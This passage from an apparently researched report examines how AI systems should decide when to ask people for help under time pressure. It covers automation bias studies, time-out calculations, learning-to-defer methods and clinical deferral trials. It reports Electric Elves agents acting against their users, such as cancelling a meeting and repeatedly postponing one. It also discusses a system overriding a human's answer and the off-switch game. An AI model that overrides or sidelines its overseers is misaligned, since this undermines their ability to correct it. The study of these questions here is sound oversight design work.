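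The countdown made experts move further towards the model's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. When wrong advice overturned a right answer, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, though each average comes from only 19 cases.

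The advice brought the typical estimate closer to the truth, but when answers were judged by which side of the 25 per cent line they fell on, it turned 38 right answers into wrong ones and only 29 wrong answers into right ones. A designer who has to act on a yes/no answer should count errors in that answer rather than rely on average accuracy.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the public pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their answer. They changed it in 17.7 per cent of trials after a 2-second look and 14.8 per cent after a 10-second look.

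When the system was wrong, its advice made people less accurate at every speed. The drop was larger after 2 seconds (44 per cent) than after 10 (31 per cent), but the difference was not significant, and the system was wrong in only two trials at each speed. As in the pathology experiment, people in a hurry relied more on the machine, but it is unclear whether they accepted more of its mistakes.

The face matching results also clearly show that human answers can be worse than none. Participants were right in 78 to 80 per cent of cases with the system's help, while the system alone would have been right in 92 per cent. They often overruled it, and were usually wrong when they did. The participants were untrained and had to judge every pair of faces. A system that asks experts only about its hardest cases should do better, but its designer still has to check that it does.

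How well people perform relative to AI models can also depend on the time available. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2 per cent of exam-style questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6 per cent with one. AI models scored 76.9 and 67.5 per cent. Part of the fall came from harder questions in the timed set, and adjusting for this raises the trainees' timed score to 56.5 per cent. The models were slightly ahead without a time limit and well ahead with one. If a designer uses unhurried experts to set the threshold at which a system asks a person, that threshold may therefore be wrong for hurried experts.

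Wrong advice can do serious harm even without a deadline. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80 per cent to 20 among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which probably built trust. These effects are far larger than the countdown's effects in the pathology experiment, so giving people more time will not be enough if the advice they see is wrong.

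### What to put on the screen

People who join a situation late need to know what has gone wrong, what still works and what will happen if they do nothing for a while. On flight 447, the messages the second pilot read out were about functions the aircraft had lost. A message that the speed readings were unreliable but the aircraft was in stable flight might have been more useful than all of them.

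A few seconds of video are better for a remote agent than one picture, because a single frame can show a flashing light while it is off. The agent should also see how old the images are and what the vehicle will do after each possible answer. An agent who knows that the vehicle will drive past the bus if they answer "No" has a reason to look again.

A yes/no question is quick to answer, but the one in Austin combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that it was some other vehicle, that the lights were off, or that the agent couldn't see any lights. It would have been safer to ask only about what was visible, with the options "red lights flashing", "stop arm out", "neither" and "can't tell", and to keep the car waiting if the agent chose "can't tell".

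People may not choose "I don't know" if the system's guess is also on the screen. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who saw AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them overrule the advice more often, but did not fully restore their willingness to admit they didn't know.

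There is only poor evidence that showing a system's reasoning helps people check its answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants with the most detailed display were more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong, than those with the plainest. They followed correct advice in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent, and rejected wrong advice in 35 per cent, compared with 44 per cent. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also increased reliance, mainly when the AI was wrong.

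In both experiments, people saw the evidence together with the AI's conclusion. A designer can instead have the system send the agent a close-up of the stop arm without the AI's conclusion, so the agent can't simply agree with it.

Whether to show the system's opinion depends partly on how much time there is. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read documents and write an essay giving a reasoned decision. When people had only 10 minutes, those who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but when they had 30 minutes, those who began alone did better. Writing an essay is very different from checking a bus, but the result fits the sensible rule of getting the person's own answer before showing the system's when there is time.

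When a person has only seconds to answer, showing them the system's opinion first may well produce better answers. But if a hurried person does best by copying the system, there is little point in asking them, and the designer should look for a way to give the person more time instead.

### When to get a second opinion

How much to trust an answer depends on how sure the system was beforehand and how often people make that particular mistake. For the school bus, Bayes' rule gives

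odds(signals on, after "No") = odds(signals on, before) × P("No" | on) / P("No" | off)

The following invented figures illustrate how much care matters. Suppose the car's camera data give a 90 per cent probability, or odds of 9 to 1, that the bus's signals are on. A careful agent answers "No" for 2 per cent of buses whose signals are on and 98 per cent of those whose signals are off. A hurried agent answers "No" for 20 per cent and 90 per cent respectively.

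| Probability that the signals are on | Careful agents | Hurried agents |
|---|---|---|
| After one "No" | 16% | 67% |
| After a second, independent "No" | 0.4% | 31% |

After a hurried "No", the signals are still more likely to be on than off. Two hurried agents are less reassuring than one careful one, so if the car can safely wait, it is better to give the first agent more time than to collect several quick answers. Even after a careful agent answers, there is a 16 per cent chance of driving past children boarding a bus, which is reason enough to ask somebody else.

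The second person should not see the first answer or the system's guess. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same pathology data and found that experts whose first estimate was wrong relied more on the model's advice when it matched their mistake. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, time pressure weakened this effect. Two people looking at the same misleading frame can also make the same mistake, and the calculation above would then be far too optimistic.

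Second opinions take up staff time, which is scarce when many vehicles request help at once, as they did during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A designer can reduce this load by requiring a second opinion only when the first answer would allow the riskier action and contradicts the system's own evidence. In Austin, a "Yes" from the agent would not have needed checking, because the car would have kept waiting.

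### When the system should refuse an answer

When no second person is available, or both people contradict the sensors, the system could refuse to act on the answer. In Austin, that would have meant staying behind the stop arms as long as the cameras showed that the signals were on.

A serious objection is that people oversee automated systems so that they can correct them, and a system that chooses which corrections to accept has taken back part of that control. The system also asked because its own judgement was in doubt, so it seems odd to let the same judgement overrule the reply. A badly designed system could ignore people exactly when they are right.

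The danger is much smaller if every conflict leads to the safer option, which the designer has chosen in advance, regardless of what the system would otherwise do. If either the car or the agent believes that the signals are on, the car waits. The agent can always make the car more cautious, but the car can override the agent only by withholding a risky action that the agent has approved. The refusal should also go straight to a supervisor who can look at better evidence and overrule it, since otherwise a car could wait for hours behind a broken-down bus whose lights are stuck on.

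Sensors fail too. On flight 447, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the speed readings had become invalid, and sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. A system that gave the warning priority over the pilot would have opposed this correction. A sensor reading should therefore block a person's answer only if the sensor has passed its own checks and, ideally, a different kind of sensor confirms the reading.

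The rule also depends on knowing which option is safer. Waiting is safer for a car facing a school bus, but not for a car on a railway crossing, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. If the designer can't say in advance which option is safer, the system has no good basis for refusing the person's answer and should normally follow it.

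## Deciding whether to ask, how long to wait and when to act

A system that gives people enough time to answer carefully may wait for someone who never answers, so its designer has to decide in advance when it should stop waiting. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California found out how much trouble setting that limit carelessly can cause.

### A time-out that cancelled the weekly meeting

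The group had built a set of office assistants called Electric Elves. Each member had a software agent named Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. *Electric Elves* (2008) explains that the team had set out to study how software agents coordinate, and had not expected the question of when an agent should act alone to become a research problem.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, report that Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past answers, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to ask before taking it. When the rules required it to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, leaving the user's colleagues in the meeting room, not knowing whether to start.

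The team then added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday made the decision itself. This helped, but some dramatic failures remained. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time-out forced it to choose. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everybody else.

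A five-minute wait suited some questions much better than others. On average, users replied in five minutes at their workstations and in an hour on a handheld computer. They took about two days to decide whether to give a talk. If replies are equally likely to arrive in any minute, as Scerri and colleagues assume, a five-minute time-out catches 63 per cent of replies from people at their desks, 8 per cent from people with a handheld and almost none about talks. The time-out was also the same whatever Friday would do when it ran out, although cancelling a meeting by mistake does more harm than guessing wrong about lunch.

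### Four strategies for an unanswered question

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time-out with a calculation based on four things. The designer estimates how good a decision the person and the agent would each make, counting both how often they are wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. The designer also needs the distribution of reply times and a *wait cost*, which is the total harm done by not having a decision yet. The wait cost never falls as the wait goes on, and it often rises at an increasing rate, because people who have already waited ten minutes resent the eleventh more than they did the first. The agent may also be able to delay the deadline, for example by postponing the meeting, which does some harm itself but reduces the wait cost afterwards.

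Writing A for the agent, H for the human and D for the action that buys time, they describe strategies such as these:

- A: the agent acts at once.
- H: the agent asks and waits for as long as it takes.
- H(T)A: the agent asks, waits for a time T at most, and then acts.
- HDA: the agent asks, buys time if no answer comes, and acts if there is still no answer.

Simply asking when unsure amounts to H, and the Electric Elves time-out was H(5)A. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) lists similar options for software that analyses data together with a person. The software can act immediately, after a fixed delay, after a calculated delay, or only once the other side has acknowledged the action. The stopping rule below is one way to calculate the delay.

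### When to stop waiting

Suppose a system has waited *t* minutes without a reply. Let *s* be the expected loss from mistakes if the system decides, *p* the expected loss if the person decides, and *w(t)* the wait cost so far. Waiting one more minute costs *w′(t)*, the rate at which the wait cost is rising. In return, there is a chance *h(t)* that the reply arrives in that minute, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and a reply averts a loss of *s* − *p*. The system should keep waiting as long as

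h(t) × (s − p) > w′(t)

The same rule follows from the expected loss of H(T)A. If *f(t)* is the probability density of reply times and *Q(T)* is the chance of no reply by time *T*, then

loss(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) [p + w(t)] dt + Q(T) [s + w(T)]

and, since h = f/Q, differentiating gives

loss′(T) = Q(T) × [w′(T) − h(T)(s − p)]

A longer time-out reduces the loss as long as the expression in square brackets is negative.

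Suppose an assistant has to tell a roomful of people whether its user is coming. The expected loss is 20 if the assistant guesses and 2 if the user decides. The user replies after 5 minutes on average, with the same chance of replying in every minute, so *h* is 0.2. The wait cost is 0.3*t*², so the first minute adds 0.3 and the tenth adds 5.7.

Waiting is worth 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 a minute and costs 0.6*t*, so the assistant should stop waiting after 6 minutes.

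| Time-out | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 20.0 |
| 2 minutes | 15.0 |
| 4 minutes | 13.0 |
| 6 minutes | 12.5 |
| 8 minutes | 12.8 |
| 10 minutes | 13.3 |
| 15 minutes | 14.9 |
| Wait without limit | 17.0 |

Any time-out between 4 and 8 minutes is almost as good as the best one, so the designer's estimates needn't be very precise. The table also shows that asking reduces the expected loss by 7.5, so it is worthwhile if interrupting the user adds less than that to the loss. Even with the best time-out, the assistant decides alone in 30 per cent of cases.

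A large error in the estimated reply time matters much more. If the user is out with a handheld and takes 15 minutes on average to reply, the six-minute time-out gives an expected loss of 22.4, which is worse than not asking. The best time-out is then two minutes, with an expected loss of 18.9. Slower people should get less time in this example, because each minute of waiting is less likely to bring an answer.

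For some decisions, the wait cost stays at zero until a deadline and then jumps, as when an airline holds a cheap fare until noon. Waiting does no harm before then, so the agent should wait for an answer until the last moment it can still buy the ticket. For the same reason, it helps to ask before the wait cost starts to rise.

The minute-by-minute rule can fail at the beginning. Nobody can read and answer a question in the first second, so the chance of a reply is zero and a system following the rule would give up immediately. If the chance of a reply rises before it falls, the designer should calculate the expected loss for a range of time-outs, as in the table, and choose the time-out with the lowest loss.

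### When no time-out is best

If the wait cost rises by a constant amount *c* per minute and the chance of a reply is also constant, neither side of the stopping rule ever changes. Whatever is right in the first minute is then right for ever. The expected loss is

loss(T) = p + c/h + (s − p − c/h) × e^(−hT)

which either rises or falls steadily as *T* increases, so the best choice is always to act at once or to wait without limit. With the figures above, the dividing line is a wait cost of 3.6 per minute. At 2 per minute, waiting without limit gives an expected loss of 12, compared with 20 for acting at once. At 5 per minute it gives 27, and the system shouldn't ask.

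Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version. If the harm from waiting doesn't build up faster over time and the chance of a reply is constant, an agent that has handed a decision to its user should leave it with the user, even if the total harm could become very large.

This argument against time-outs assumes that a user who has been silent for three hours is as likely to reply in the next minute as one who has only just received the question. That is unlikely, because a long silence suggests that the person isn't there.

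Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the user is at their desk and replies in 5 minutes on average, and a 30 per cent chance that they are out and take an hour on average. Each minute of waiting adds 1 to the loss. After 12 minutes of silence, the chance that the user is out has risen to 79 per cent, and waiting longer is no longer worthwhile. Waiting up to 12 minutes and then acting if there is no reply has an expected loss of 14, compared with 20 for acting at once and 23.5 for waiting without limit.

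The average reply time in this example is 21.5 minutes. A designer who knew only the average and assumed a constant chance of a reply would conclude that the system should never ask. Recording where people were when they received each question is therefore worthwhile.

### What it is worth paying for more time

In the example with the accelerating wait cost, suppose the assistant can halve that cost from the start by warning everyone of a possible delay, so they can do something else in the meantime. The best time-out then rises from 6 minutes to 12, and the expected loss falls from 12.5 to 8.8. The warning is worth giving if it adds less than about 3.7 to the expected loss. If the designer leaves the time-out at 6 minutes, that limit drops to 2.5.

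The assistant can also gain time later. Suppose that after six minutes without a reply it can postpone the meeting by six minutes, so that the loss from waiting starts rising from the beginning again. Its expected loss is then 12.5, as it was at the start, whereas guessing would have an expected loss of 20. Postponing at that moment therefore reduces the expected loss by at least 7.5.

If every postponement carries a penalty of 5, the assistant has the same reason to postpone again six minutes later, and will keep doing so until the user replies. A fixed penalty could easily lead to the same result as the Friday that postponed a meeting almost 50 times, although that Friday was following a learned rule rather than this calculation. Scerri and colleagues point out that each delay annoys people more than the last, so the penalty should rise with each one. They also effectively banned a fourth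 postponement.

They found that buying time helps most when the user is neither very quick nor very slow to reply. A quick user would have answered soon anyway, and a slow one probably won't answer even with the extra time. In their estimates for a small meeting, where a higher score is better, asking and then acting scored 41.9 if the user was in the office, and buying time as well raised this only to 42.05. If the user was away from the department, buying time lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0. Acting at once scored 14.8 in both cases.

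Waiting indefinitely scored −277 with the user in the office and about −60 million with the user away. The second figure is so extreme because of the assumption that the wait cost grows exponentially, and it shouldn't be taken literally.

The team built this reasoning into Friday as a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to plan a series of actions when their results are uncertain. This let each Friday change strategy when its user moved, and let users add their own rules, such as a ban on moving meetings to lunchtime. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and never repeated the earlier disasters. Their remaining mistakes were typically no worse than asking a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but they come from a before-and-after comparison in the designers' own research group. Some users also began to arrive a minute or two early in case their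 Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

Most designers won't need a full planning program. The team also studied a different decision, when to stop taking offers to give a talk, in which conditions hardly changed from week to week. Three lines of code that waited for a while and then acted closed the bidding at nearly the same times as the planning program did.

### The off-switch game with a price on delay

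Sometimes the system already has a plan and only needs to know whether to go ahead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this simply with a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, where a negative *U* means harm, but it is unsure what *U* is. It can take the action, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

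Without asking, the best the robot can do is to act if *U* is positive on average and otherwise switch itself off. This is worth max(E[U], 0). A human who always decides correctly allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, because the human blocks only harmful actions. It is zero if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad.

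In the game, waiting does no harm, but a loss from delay is easy to add. Suppose *U* is 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting for approval is worth 7 because the human blocks the harmful action, so the gain from waiting is 6. If delay causes an expected loss of *c*, waiting is better only when *c* is less than 6. If the loss occurs only when the human approves the action, as when a ticket's price rises in the meantime, waiting is better only when that loss is less than 6/0.7, or about 8.6.

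People make mistakes as well. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the gain becomes

6 − 13e − c

A careful answer with a 5 per cent error rate and a loss of 3 from delay gives a net gain of 2.35. A hurried answer with a 25 per cent error rate and a loss of only 1 from delay gives 1.75. The slower answer is better here, even though the loss from delay is three times as large.

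Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently, assuming that most mistakes happen when little is at stake. They find that the robot has less reason to wait if the human is unreliable or if it is already fairly sure what the human wants. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. The human in their game also knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and lets each side see only part of the situation, which is closer to the position of a remote worker looking at a single picture.

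### What asking for help can guarantee

Both of these models treat a mistake as a loss that can be weighed against other losses. But some mistakes are final, and a system that makes thousands of decisions may need to avoid all such mistakes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask whether a system can avoid them while asking for help less and less often. Their agent starts with no experience, and at each step it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step.

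Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, chosen so that the agent learns nothing about one region from an answer in another. The agent never asks about most regions, so it has to guess in them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over enough steps the probability of a catastrophe approaches 1.

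The prospects are much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn from examples, and if an action that is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues give a method for this case. The agent normally follows what it has learned, but it asks the mentor whenever a situation is too different from those it has already asked about, and occasionally at random. Over time, its risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps in which it asks falls towards zero.

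Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that also have to do their job well in a world where some actions can't be undone, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They say the method isn't ready for practical use. One reason is that when a situation takes many numbers to describe, the agent's rate of questions falls very slowly as it gains experience. With ten numbers, a thousandfold increase in experience lowers their bound on the share of steps with a question by only about 27 per cent.

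For decisions under time pressure, the main limitation is that the setup assumes the mentor answers instantly. In each step, the agent sees the situation, decides whether to ask, gets the answer and then acts. The mentor is always available, and the situation doesn't change before the agent acts. This may be realistic for a surgical robot that can safely hold still while a surgeon decides, but not for a car at 50 km/h, which keeps moving while it waits. The guarantee can carry over to a slower mentor only if the system has a holding action that stays safe until the answer arrives.

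Even a few late answers matter when the aim is to avoid every catastrophe. Suppose a system asks 1,000 questions and 1 per cent of the answers come too late, so it has to guess ten times. If each guess has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 per cent.

Late help can also teach a system the wrong lesson. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) studies robots that learn from an expert who takes over when something goes wrong. An expert who steps in just before the robot hits a tree shows it how to swerve away from trees, but not how to avoid heading for one. The paper proposes using the time and place of each intervention to work out which earlier actions made it necessary. A system that keeps its experts' answers for training should therefore record how late each answer came.

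### Overconfidence, and how much margin to add

The stopping rule depends on *s*, the expected loss if the system decides by itself, which the system often has to estimate from its own confidence. Suppose a wrong guess by the meeting assistant causes a loss of 100 and the assistant is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so that *s* is 20. If it estimates its error rate at only 5 per cent, it puts *s* at 5 and waits 1 minute instead of 6, which raises the true expected loss from 12.5 to 17.0. If it estimates its error rate at 2 per cent or less, it doesn't ask at all.

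In this example, overestimating the system's error rate does less harm than underestimating it by the same amount. An assistant that puts its error rate at 35 per cent waits 11 minutes, and its expected loss is 13.7.

Overconfidence matters even more when delay causes losses. In the off-switch game, suppose the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, which implies a 31 per cent chance of harm. Waiting for approval then gains about 2.0. If the robot wrongly puts the standard deviation at 2, it calculates a gain of only 0.004. It still asks in the original game because delay loses nothing, so any gain is enough. But if delay loses even 0.01, it acts without asking.

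*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another route, and warns against building AI systems on models that don't account for their own uncertainty. Exaggerating the uncertainty also causes problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that while an overconfident agent is hard to correct, an underconfident one is ineffective.

A designer can set a sensible margin from the system's record by collecting past cases in which it reported about the same confidence and counting how many it got wrong. The designer then uses the upper end of the confidence interval for that error rate instead of the system's own estimate. For example, if the assistant reports a 5 per cent chance of error but was wrong in 14 of 200 such cases, its observed error rate is 7 per cent, with a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit of about 11 per cent. Using 11 per cent instead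 of 5 raises the time-out from 1 minute to 3. As with late answers, it takes 59 cases without an error to bring the upper limit down to 5 per cent.

To keep this record accurate, the designer needs to know how often the system is wrong when it doesn't ask. The random questions in Plaut and colleagues' method suggest a way to find out. After the system has acted, it can send a person a small random sample of its confident decisions to check. The person can take their time because nobody is waiting for the answers. A model trained to defer can use the same data to learn where it does worse than the person.

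Past cases don't help much with situations unlike any of them. Both versions of the guarantee assume that the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem in their later paper. When the system has fewer than a few dozen comparable cases, the designer should set a high *s* by hand or have the system ask regardless of its confidence, as A2H does for irreversible actions.

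A margin for error makes the system wait longer, which is a risk if the loss from waiting is also uncertain. The designer can test a time-out by checking how much it could lose at both ends of the plausible range. Suppose the designer knows only that *s* lies between 5 and 20. A one-minute time-out could lose 4.5 more than the best choice, a six-minute time-out could lose 3.2 more, and a three-minute time-out could lose at most about 1.2 more.

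## Learning from clinical systems that defer to doctors

The stopping rule needs estimates of how often the system and the person are wrong. Medicine is a good field for estimating both error rates from past cases, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis often shows who was right. Time budgets in medicine also vary widely. A screening mammogram can wait days for a reader, while a patient with sepsis can get much worse within hours.

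### Comparing the model's errors with the doctor's

A system that learns to defer has two trained parts. The *predictor*, *h*, gives an answer for each case *x*. The *rejector*, *r*, decides whether the system uses that answer (*r* = 0) or passes the case to an expert (*r* = 1). Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the two together to minimise an expected loss. If every mistake counts as 1, the loss is

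L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where *y* is the truth, *m* is the expert's answer, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. The last term, *c(x)*, is the cost of consulting the expert, measured in mistakes. The loss is lowest if the system defers whenever

P(model wrong | x) > P(expert wrong | x) + c(x)

The idea goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). One of its examples is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the model should decide those cases itself despite its uncertainty.

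An invented example shows how much this can matter. Out of 1,000 patients, 800 have pigmented lesions. The model is wrong on 10 per cent of these and the doctor on 2 per cent. The other 200 have unpigmented lesions, where the model is wrong on 30 per cent and the doctor on 40 per cent. Each consultation counts as 0.03 mistakes.

| Rule | Wrong diagnoses | Consultations | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
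| Model decides every case | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Doctor decides every case | 96 | 1,000 | 126 |
| Ask when the model is less than 80% sure | 160 | 200 | 166 |
| Ask when the doctor is better by more than 0.03 | 76 | 800 | 100 |

The confidence threshold does worse than never asking the doctor, because it sends the doctor only cases where the doctor does worse than the model. The best rule instead keeps the cases the model is unsure about and sends the doctor the ones it is fairly sure about.

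Madras and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty for each deferral gives the same result as learning to defer if the expert's expected loss is the same on every case. A plain confidence threshold is therefore reasonable for an expert who is equally good at every kind of case. Few doctors are, and a doctor's accuracy may vary even more if they have to decide some cases in a hurry.

### A predictor that relies on the expert

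Mozannar and Sontag train the system by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For each past case, training minimises

−log p(y | x) − 1{m = y} × log p(defer | x)

which rewards the model for giving a high probability to the true answer and, if the expert was right, for giving a high probability to deferring as well. They prove that this training objective is *consistent*, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model it leads to the best deferral rule. The earlier method of Madras and colleagues lacks this guarantee.

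Training the predictor and the deferral rule together lets the predictor specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients and an expert who is always right about the larger group. A simple model fitted to all the patients does badly on both groups, but one that leaves the larger group to the expert can do well on the smaller one.

Specialising is a disadvantage if the expert may not answer in time. The loss ignores the predictor's output on deferred cases, so the predictor can be poor on them. If the system falls back on the predictor after a time-out, the error rate on those cases may be much higher than the overall accuracy suggests. Madras and colleagues mention limiting this by stopping the deferral decision from influencing how the predictor learns. A designer could also keep a second model, trained on all cases, for use after a time-out.

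Most of the experts in this early work were simulated, so they could not respond late. Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining real decisions and used partly artificial data. Mozannar and Sontag used some human answers for everyday images, but their chest X-ray experts were simulated.

### What has changed since 2020

Later methods defer to doctors less often for the same accuracy. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. In a test on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), their system deferred 36 per cent of patients, compared with 69 per cent without the estimate, and scored the same on a standard measure of accuracy. Other researchers have extended the approach to decisions made in several steps and to experts with limited capacity.

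An October 2026 paper questions the assumption that a system must adopt the answer it asked for. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, let the system correct the expert's answer first. If *M* is the expert's numerical answer and *h* the model's, the final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h)

where Δ is a correction that the system learns from past answers and fixes before it asks.

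Suppose an expert's forecasts are on average 4 units too high, with a random error of about 1 unit. Their average squared error is 16 + 1 = 17, and the model's is 16. If asking the expert adds 5 to the loss, a system that must use the raw answer should never ask, because its total loss would be 17 + 5 = 22 instead of 16. Once the system has learned to subtract 4 from the expert's forecasts, asking gives a total loss of 1 + 5 = 6.

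An expert looks worse than they are while the system is still learning to correct their answers, so a system that stops consulting the expert too soon never learns how good the corrected answers could be. The method of Montreuil and colleagues allows for errors in the learned correction and keeps consulting experts whose corrected answers could still prove good. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the average excess loss per decision falls towards zero. In tests on four data streams, the method had a lower total loss than seven others that used the expert's answers unchanged.

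This method could help when hurried experts make predictable mistakes. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the countdown made experts move further towards the model's estimate. A correction based on the gap between the two answers could undo some of that shift if it were steady enough, but it could not fix random slips. The method also assumes that the system receives the correct answer after every decision, which is normal in weather forecasting but not in medicine, where few healthy people have a biopsy. It further assumes that the expert always answers before the system has to act.

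### CoDoC: when to trust a model nobody can change

Hospitals often can't retrain the diagnostic AI they buy, because regulation or the manufacturer prevents it. CoDoC, which researchers at Google and DeepMind published in 2023, was designed to work with such "locked" models. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022), the full preprint, explains the method.

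CoDoC learns from the AI's confidence score in each past case, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, then defers to clinicians at the scores where they did better. These scores are typically in the middle of the range, where the AI is least sure. The designer chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

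With only a few hundred past cases, many different cut-off scores can look equally good. CoDoC smooths the estimates so that one unusual patient doesn't move the cut-off much. Compared with a direct search for the best cut-offs, smoothing helped when Dvijotham and colleagues had little data and made almost no difference when they had plenty.

Their main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle a disagreement. One version of CoDoC either let the AI decide alone or passed the case to this whole process. It found 68.3 per cent of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.9 per cent of the other women, compared with 67.6 and 96.1 per cent for the readers without AI. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report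 25 per cent fewer false positives, although the two percentages for women correctly cleared imply a reduction nearer to 20 per cent.

In a US test with a different AI, CoDoC and the radiologists both found 96.7 per cent of cancers, but CoDoC correctly cleared 90.9 per cent of women without cancer, compared with 84.5 per cent for the radiologists. The test included only about 30 cancers, so CoDoC and the radiologists each missed one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for finding 29 out of 30 runs from about 83 to almost 100 per cent.

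The tuberculosis results are more mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues used CoDoC to combine radiologists with each of five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the systems but brought no significant improvement for the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test cases and choose up to ten ranges of scores in which to defer. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly beat the AI alone. Asking a person only when the AI's score is doubtful could therefore add very little for those systems.

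All these results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical" and say it did not take place in real clinical settings. The clinicians gave their opinions on a normal stream of cases, most of them from healthy patients. In a hospital that used CoDoC, they would see mainly doubtful cases and might read them differently.

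*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a 2025 system that takes the same approach to judging liver scarring. It reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92 per cent on its test sets. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model at recognising early scarring, so dividing the cases between them could help.

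### A trial in which a person read every scan

The best clinical evidence comes from a Swedish randomised trial of almost 106,000 women, reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI helped to decide how many radiologists read each one. It gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or above. If the AI failed to process a scan, the scan went through the standard procedure.

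| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

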